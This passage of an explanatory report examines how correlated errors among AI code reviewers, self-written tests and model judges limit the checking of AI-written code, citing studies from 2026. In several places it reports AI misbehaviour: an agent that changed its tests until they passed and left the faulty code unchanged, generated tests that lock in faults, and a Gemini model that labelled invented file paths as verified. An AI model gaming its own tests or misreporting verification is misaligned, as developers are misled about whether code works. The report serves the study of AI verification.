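| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Using reviewers from different vendors does not guarantee independence. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation in Kohli's test, consistent with the negligible effect of prompt style on shared coding failures. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the correlation and reduced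 the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9.

Unanimous agreement among Kohli's nine judges was weaker evidence than nine independent votes would be. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on about 9% of those. The panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two similar datasets the best member beat the panel. The *SynthAVE* panel did outperform each of its judges, so voting can help.

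A panel with a higher effective number of judges does not always make better decisions. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, which gave an effective number of 3.8 and a majority vote that was right 91.5% of the time. The three leading models from different vendors had an effective number of only 1.4, yet their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. The small models made different mistakes from the leading ones, but they also made more mistakes.

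None of these panels reviewed code. Kohli warns that correlations may differ in code review, and a reviewer's written findings contain more information than a vote. A developer can check one well-supported report that the code charges a customer twice, even if four other reviewers missed it.

### When one reviewer can block a change

*The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human inspection, proposes that a change go ahead only if several reviewing agents all agree, so any one of them can block it. The effective number does not apply to this rule because it describes the variance of an average. A defect escapes only if every reviewer misses it, and the average correlation between pairs of reviewers does not determine how often that happens.

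Suppose five reviewers each miss 30% of defects, and the correlation between any two reviewers' misses is 0.5. There are many ways to produce these figures, including the following two:

- **A shared blind spot:** all five reviewers miss 15% of the defects and all five find another 35%. Each has an independent 30% chance of missing any of the rest. Together they miss about 15% of all defects.
- **A group of hard defects:** all five reviewers find 54% of the defects. Each has an independent 65% chance of missing any of the others. Together they miss about 5%.

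The effective number is 1.7 in both cases, but three times as many defects escape in the first. The first case is the main concern if the five reviewers run on the same model, because repeated reviews can't remove a blind spot.

When any reviewer can block a change, correlated errors make the panel miss more defects but block fewer sound changes. If each of five reviewers independently objects to 16% of sound changes, the panel will block about 58% of them. If all five raise the same false alarms, it will block only 16%. The formula's single ρ treats all errors alike, so it can't represent both effects.

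A blocking rule makes most sense when reviewers approve too readily. Agarwal reports that Jain and colleagues found model judges recognised 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. They also found that letting a minority veto an output worked about twice as well as an ensemble of 14 models. GPT-4o rejected most correct programs under the long prompt, so with reviewers like that, a veto would block nearly everything.

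### Two months of reviews by several vendors' models

The team that Stone studied collected the most relevant data on code. From April to June 2026, it sent each piece of work to between two and four models, which reviewed it separately, and a person then reconciled their reports. Stone analysed 18 pieces of work with 154 confirmed issues, and no model found more than about 64% of the issues in the work it reviewed.

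Of the 154 issues, 87 (56.5%) were found by only one model each, so removing any reviewer would have lost some of them. In the pairs of models that shared the most work, both models found 35% to 45% of the issues that either one found. Severity made no noticeable difference to how easily the models found an issue.

Stone calculates that models from one provider covered an average of 33.6% of the issues, models from two covered 57.1% and models from three covered 74.6%. These figures exaggerate the benefit of adding a provider, because Stone counts a provider as missing every issue in work it never reviewed. For example, Moonshot's Kimi found 47 of the 100 issues in the work it received, but Stone calculates its coverage as 47 of 154. Part of the gain from adding a second provider therefore comes from work that the first never reviewed.

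The list of confirmed issues consists almost entirely of what the models reported, so it leaves out any defect they all missed, and the five providers together reach 100% coverage by definition. A Claude model helped draft the list and was also one of the reviewers. The study covers a single organisation and has not been peer reviewed. Stone reports no false-alarm rates, but warns that more models mean more false findings to sort through, including invented file paths that a Gemini model labelled as verified. Stone recommends using such a panel as a first pass, not to decide whether to merge.

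The team never ran one model twice on identical code, so the corpus can't show whether a second session of the same model would have found as much as a different vendor's model. In some sessions, Claude Opus reviewed code that Opus had written, without seeing the original conversation. On two pieces of work, these sessions missed defects that other vendors' models caught. But they alone caught six of the confirmed issues, including what Stone considers the most consequential defects missed by the rest of the panel.

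## Checks that do not rest on a model's opinion

Running OpenSSL exposed a mistake that all ten reviewing agents had made, and the result did not depend on how confident they were. Reviewers that only read the code, such as those in the contest experiment by Xiang and colleagues, get no such result.

Several tools can check code without relying on a model's opinion. A type checker works out what kind of value each variable holds and reports code that, for example, subtracts a date from a price. Static analysis searches code for patterns that often cause trouble, such as opening a file and never closing it. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. A formal proof shows that the code satisfies a mathematical statement for every possible input, and software checks each step of the proof. None of these results depends on which model wrote the code or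 how convincing its comments are.

Each tool, though, compares the code with a standard that someone has to supply. A type checker's rules come mostly from the programming language, but the expected output in a test or the statement to be proved comes from whoever wrote it. If the author model wrote it, code based on the model's misunderstanding can pass every check.

### How a misread date passes every check

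Suppose a company asks an agent for a function that deducts leave "from the first date to the last" from an employee's balance. The company counts both dates, so leave from Monday 2 March to Friday 6 March uses five days. The agent writes code that subtracts the first date from the last, which gives four. It then writes two tests based on the same reading, and both pass. One checks that the function deducts four days for leave from 2 to 6 March, and the other checks that it deducts nothing for leave that starts and ends on 2 March.

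A reviewer from the same model family then checks the pull request. If it also interprets the phrase as the difference between two dates, it finds that the request, the code and the tests agree. The second test could have revealed the mistake, since an employee who takes a day off should lose a day. But a reviewer that has accepted the rule may treat that test as a sensible edge case.

| Check | Result | Reason |
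|---|---|---|
| Type checker | Pass | The function takes two dates and returns a whole number |
| Static analysis | Pass | Subtracting dates is not a suspicious pattern |
| The author's tests | Pass | Their expected answer is also four |
| Line coverage | 100% | It measures which lines ran, not whether the result was right |
| Formal proof | Pass | The statement is that the result equals the last date minus the first |
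| An example from the payroll office | Fail | Its expected answer is five |

Even mutation testing, a stricter measure of a test suite, is misleading here. A tool makes slightly changed copies of the code, called mutants, and counts how many fail a test. One possible mutant adds 1 to the result, which makes the function correct, but it fails a test and so raises the suite's score.

### The argument for an external specification

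Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that AI review is circular in cases like this one. The argument has five steps:

1. Without an external specification, the author and the reviewer both reason from the code. The reviewer can check the code against itself but not against what the user wanted.
2. Adding a second judge reduces errors only if the two judges fail independently.
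3. Two models of one family share an architecture, training data and a reward signal. They are "two samples from the same prior", so together they miss almost as much as either does alone.
4. A model from another family makes somewhat different errors but still has nothing to compare the code with.
5. An executable specification provides the missing reference. It states a required result, such as a deduction of five days for leave from Monday to Friday, and a program checks it.

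Zietsman concludes that teams should write such specifications first, test the code's behaviour with automated checks, and use AI review mainly for structural questions, such as whether a change fits the system's design.

The first step applies to some reviews more than others. Many reviewers receive the user's request, which is an external specification if it is precise. If it is vague, both models have to make assumptions about what the user wants, as in the leave example.

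Only the first of the paper's three hypotheses has experimental data behind it. It holds that related models repeat each other's errors instead of cancelling them out. The second is that executable specifications turn a problem people can understand only in hindsight into one an expert can analyse in advance. The third is that the defects no specification can catch form a well-defined group. Zietsman proposes a classification of these defects but says it is untested.

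The data come from three small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug per function. In the first, Claude reviewed textbook bugs, such as a faulty leap-year rule, and found every one in all five runs, which did not support the hypothesis. The second used bugs that broke the conventions of a particular trade. Claude found three of them in every run, one in four of the five runs, and one in none. The bug it never found was a wrong method for estimating interest rates between known points, in code that looked ordinary.

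The third experiment had four reviewers. The table shows in how many of five runs each one found the bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
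| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex had identical scores, while Amazon Q, which belongs to the same model family as Claude, did much worse on two of the bugs that the other two always found. Zietsman suggests that Amazon's further training narrowed the model's knowledge. Five functions are too few to settle whether a model's family determines which bugs it misses, but these results don't support that idea.

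The reasoning also has a gap, because two samples from one population can differ. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the programmers come from one population, yet in the earlier numerical example a second program failed on only 34% of the cases where the first did. Two reviewers from one population miss as much as a single reviewer only if all their misses are blind spots.

A second review by the same model may add little when a bug involves knowledge of trade conventions. Claude scored either 0 or 5 on nine of the ten bugs of this kind, so a second Claude review would have added almost nothing. A second reading seems to help more with ordinary programming errors, since GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failing contest programs that way.

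The executable specifications caught every bug, but the people who wrote them knew which bugs to target. The first run of the second experiment may be more informative, because comments accidentally left in the functions stated the correct convention and Claude could compare the code with them. Zietsman had to remove the comments to test review without a specification. A plain sentence such as "both the first and the last day count" may therefore help a reviewer considerably, even if no program enforces it.

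Zietsman acknowledges that if a specification is wrong, the automated checks will confirm the wrong behaviour. An agent that writes the leave specification itself could easily put four days in it.

### Tests that confirm the fault

When a model writes both the code and its tests, passing those tests is weak evidence that the code is right. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program over several stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. In a comparison of attempts at the same stage, the hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time when the agent's tests had passed and 47.9% when they had failed.

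Incomplete testing doesn't explain every failure. In 239 stages that started from sound code, the agent's checks covered every stated criterion and passed, but the code failed the hidden tests. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of those failures.

An agent can also change its tests to fit the code. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of programs for engineering simulations, describes an agent that revised its tests until they passed and left the code unchanged. That code failed three of five benchmark checks.

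In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much the code misleads the model that writes the tests. They collected faulty solutions to tasks from three sets of Python problems, kept those hardest to expose, and had five models write tests. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

Tests that the models wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new session from the task description alone. Giving a model the code as well as the description lowered detection by about 13 percentage points, to almost the same level as giving it only the code. The models seem to have made little use of the description when they also had the code.

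The tests based on the description alone detected more faults than the others, even though they often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently. Neither the number of tests nor line coverage explained the difference, and Konstantinou and colleagues take the result as a sign that these tests had better expected results. For the leave function, reading the code might lead a model to test a holiday that starts and ends on the same day, but it would also suggest that the expected result is zero.

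A fresh session still left three-quarters of these faults undetected. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly found that models' tests detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the models received an explicit specification and inputs that triggered the fault. Both studies selected difficult faults, so detection rates for everyday defects may be higher.

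In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026), five models produced expected results from written requirements for ten known Java bugs, without seeing the code. These agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program. However, Ma had derived the requirements from the bug fixes, so they already described the correct behaviour.

### What happens when the tests are merged

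A test that treats faulty behaviour as correct can cause problems long after the review. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, took 145 merged pull requests from three large Python projects and introduced small faults that the projects' own tests did not catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed lines. It was given the code from before the pull request and the faulty version of the changed code, but not the correct version.

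Between 8% and 17% of the resulting tests, depending on the project, passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they enforced the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and revealed it. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions. In one case, the introduced fault made an ordinary function call raise an error, and the new test passed only if the call raised that error.

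Test-writing tools usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code. A tool that follows this rule discards any test that reveals a fault in the code and keeps any that treats the faulty behaviour as correct. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests only to count them.

Of the enforcing tests followed through later pull requests, 83% to 91% still enforced the fault at the end. In a real project, a developer who corrects the leave function two years later would see two tests fail and might conclude that the correction was wrong.

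In this experiment, the model was asked to write tests that covered the changed lines, not to look for faults, and a tool created the faults by making mechanical edits. The figures therefore reflect a common way of generating tests more than what a model could find if it were given the requirement and told to look for violations.

### Do tests by another model find more?

In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared tests written by the model that repaired a program with tests written by other models. They used programs that an upgrade of Python, Node.js or SQLite had broken, often without an error message. Four models first wrote test inputs based on the release notes, then repaired the programs by choosing from a menu of code fragments. The expected outputs came from running the original program on the old version. Misreading the release notes could therefore affect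 a model's choice of inputs but not the expected outputs.

Across all the test tasks, Qwen3-8B's own inputs let through 33.0% of its wrong repairs, while inputs from GPT-5.6-luna let through 17.0%. The difference may be due to GPT-5.6-luna's greater ability rather than its being a separate test writer, since it is the stronger model and wrote usable inputs for about twice as many tasks.

On the 21 tasks for which every model had written usable inputs, a model's own inputs failed to expose an average of 16.1% of its wrong repairs, compared with 18.7% for other models' inputs. As in the crossed contrast, constant differences in skill cancel out.

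OpenAI made two of the four models and Alibaba the other two, so the published figures also allow a comparison by developer. Test inputs from the other model by the same developer let through 14.7% of wrong repairs, and inputs from the other developer's models let through 20.6%. Using a different developer's model brought no benefit here. Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the test writer's ability matters more than its independence, but they treat this as a hypothesis because they made the comparison after seeing the results and each model had only 30 to 70 wrong repairs.

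*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) found some advantage in using a second vendor's model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote initial test suites for four Python modules, and a second model then received a list of the surviving mutants and wrote tests to catch them. Another instance of Claude Sonnet 5 caught 78% of them on average. GPT-5.6-terra caught 17.8 percentage points more, with a 95% interval of 3.9 to 34.7.

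Much of that gap comes from a single run, and some of it comes from technical failures. An earlier experiment by Otterson appeared to show an overwhelming effect (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶), but almost all of it came from a length limit that cut off one model's replies. Automatic scoring removes a model's opinion from the verdict, but the testing setup can still favour one vendor.

Neither experiment tests whether a second model would avoid the mistake in the leave example by counting both days, as the company does. One took its expected answers from an old program that already worked, and the other treated the existing code as correct, so they compare only how well models choose inputs or detect changes to code.

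### What an outside verdict adds

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) compared coding agents' opinions of their own work with the results of hidden tests based on the developers' tests. They gave ten agents chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of real Python projects. Each request built on whatever code the agent had left after the previous one. The agents tended to submit their work once their own tests passed, but on average they completed 51% of the chains.

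The same ten models, which include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, then reviewed pairs of implementations, one correct and one incorrect, that a single model had written for the same request. The reviewers' verdicts were right 53% of the time. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect versions, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. GPT-5 did much better when it ranked its own patches in a new context, with near-perfect results, which suggests that a model's success at such ranking is a poor guide to the accuracy of its verdicts on subtler defects.

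In another experiment, an agent whose code failed the hidden tests was told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the code. This raised chain completion from 51% to 59%, with gains ranging from 1 to 22 percentage points across models. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke. For two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the original message.

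The message worked because it came from tests that the agent could not see or change. Most teams have no such tests for a new feature. When Cuadron and Gupta also randomly rejected one in ten correct submissions, completion fell by no more than 2 points, so even a slightly unreliable outside check can be useful.

### Comparing separately written versions

Differential testing needs no expected answers. A team runs two or more versions of a program on the same input and compares the outputs. As *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains, if versions that should behave identically give different outputs, at least one of them must be wrong. Matching outputs suggest that the versions are right but don't prove it.

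If the code's behaviour should stay the same, as in the study of programs broken by upgrades, its output can be compared with that of an older version. The reliability of this check depends heavily on the choice of input. With typical inputs alone, 41.0% of the possible wrong repairs in that study passed. Adding one unusual input, which the researchers wrote from the release note, reduced this to 6.5%.

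A model can also search for inputs that make two programs behave differently. *Mokav* (Etemadi and Su, 2024) describes a tool that prompts a model for such inputs, runs both programs on them and returns the results to the model. The tool found a difference for 1,255 of 1,535 pairs (81.7%). The model may propose useless inputs, but any difference the tool reports comes from running the programs.

A new feature has no older version to compare against, so a team would have to ask for several new ones. Suppose the author has misread the request for the leave function, and each new version has a 60% chance of containing the same mistake. Three new versions will all repeat it in 0.6³, or 22%, of cases. In the other 78%, at least one will give a different answer. If the chance is 95%, as it might be for a shared blind spot, all three will repeat the mistake in 86% of cases and the comparison will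 find nothing. It would often have missed the circumcircle error, which agents from several vendors made.

Majority voting discards some of the information in a disagreement. If three versions deduct four days and one deducts five, the majority is wrong. *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (2024) notes that when a model writes variants of a faulty program, the variants are likely to keep the fault. Its method therefore treats any output that differs from the original program's as a sign of a defect, even if only one variant produces it.

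That rule will sometimes raise a false alarm, because the version that differs from the others may be the wrong one. For the leave function, the comparison shows that someone needs to check whether both days count, but it doesn't show which answer is right. The sensible response is to ask the payroll office.

### Do people and AI reviewers find the same defects?

A human reviewer who knows the company's leave rules could supply the missing fact without a test. It is hard to establish how often people catch what AI reviewers miss, because the available studies mostly compare the kinds of comments each makes. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), AI reviewers concentrate on defects and code improvements, while people also ask questions, discuss testing and pass on knowledge. Comments about understanding the code made up 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written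 code and 17% of their comments on agent-written code.

The question "Does this include the last day?" would count as a comment about understanding, although it could expose a defect that an AI reviewer might report as a logic error. Comparing categories therefore doesn't show whether two reviewers found the same defect, also because two comments in the same category may concern different lines.

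The 31% ceiling in *SWE-PRBench* is closer to a measure of overlap, but the paper's list of issues comes from human comments, so it can't be used to count the real defects that the models found and people missed.

Records of human review are also sparse. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects and found that 61% had no recorded review. Other agents wrote most of the comments on the rest. Of the human comments, 28% were instructions to an agent, not assessments of the code. People may have read changes without commenting, and the data don't show defects that developers fixed without mentioning them.

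A reliable count of the overlap would need people and models to review the same changes separately, and both sets of reviews to be checked against a list of defects that came from neither group. Some of those defects would have to break rules that appear nowhere in the code or the request, because people who know the business should have the greatest advantage in finding those.
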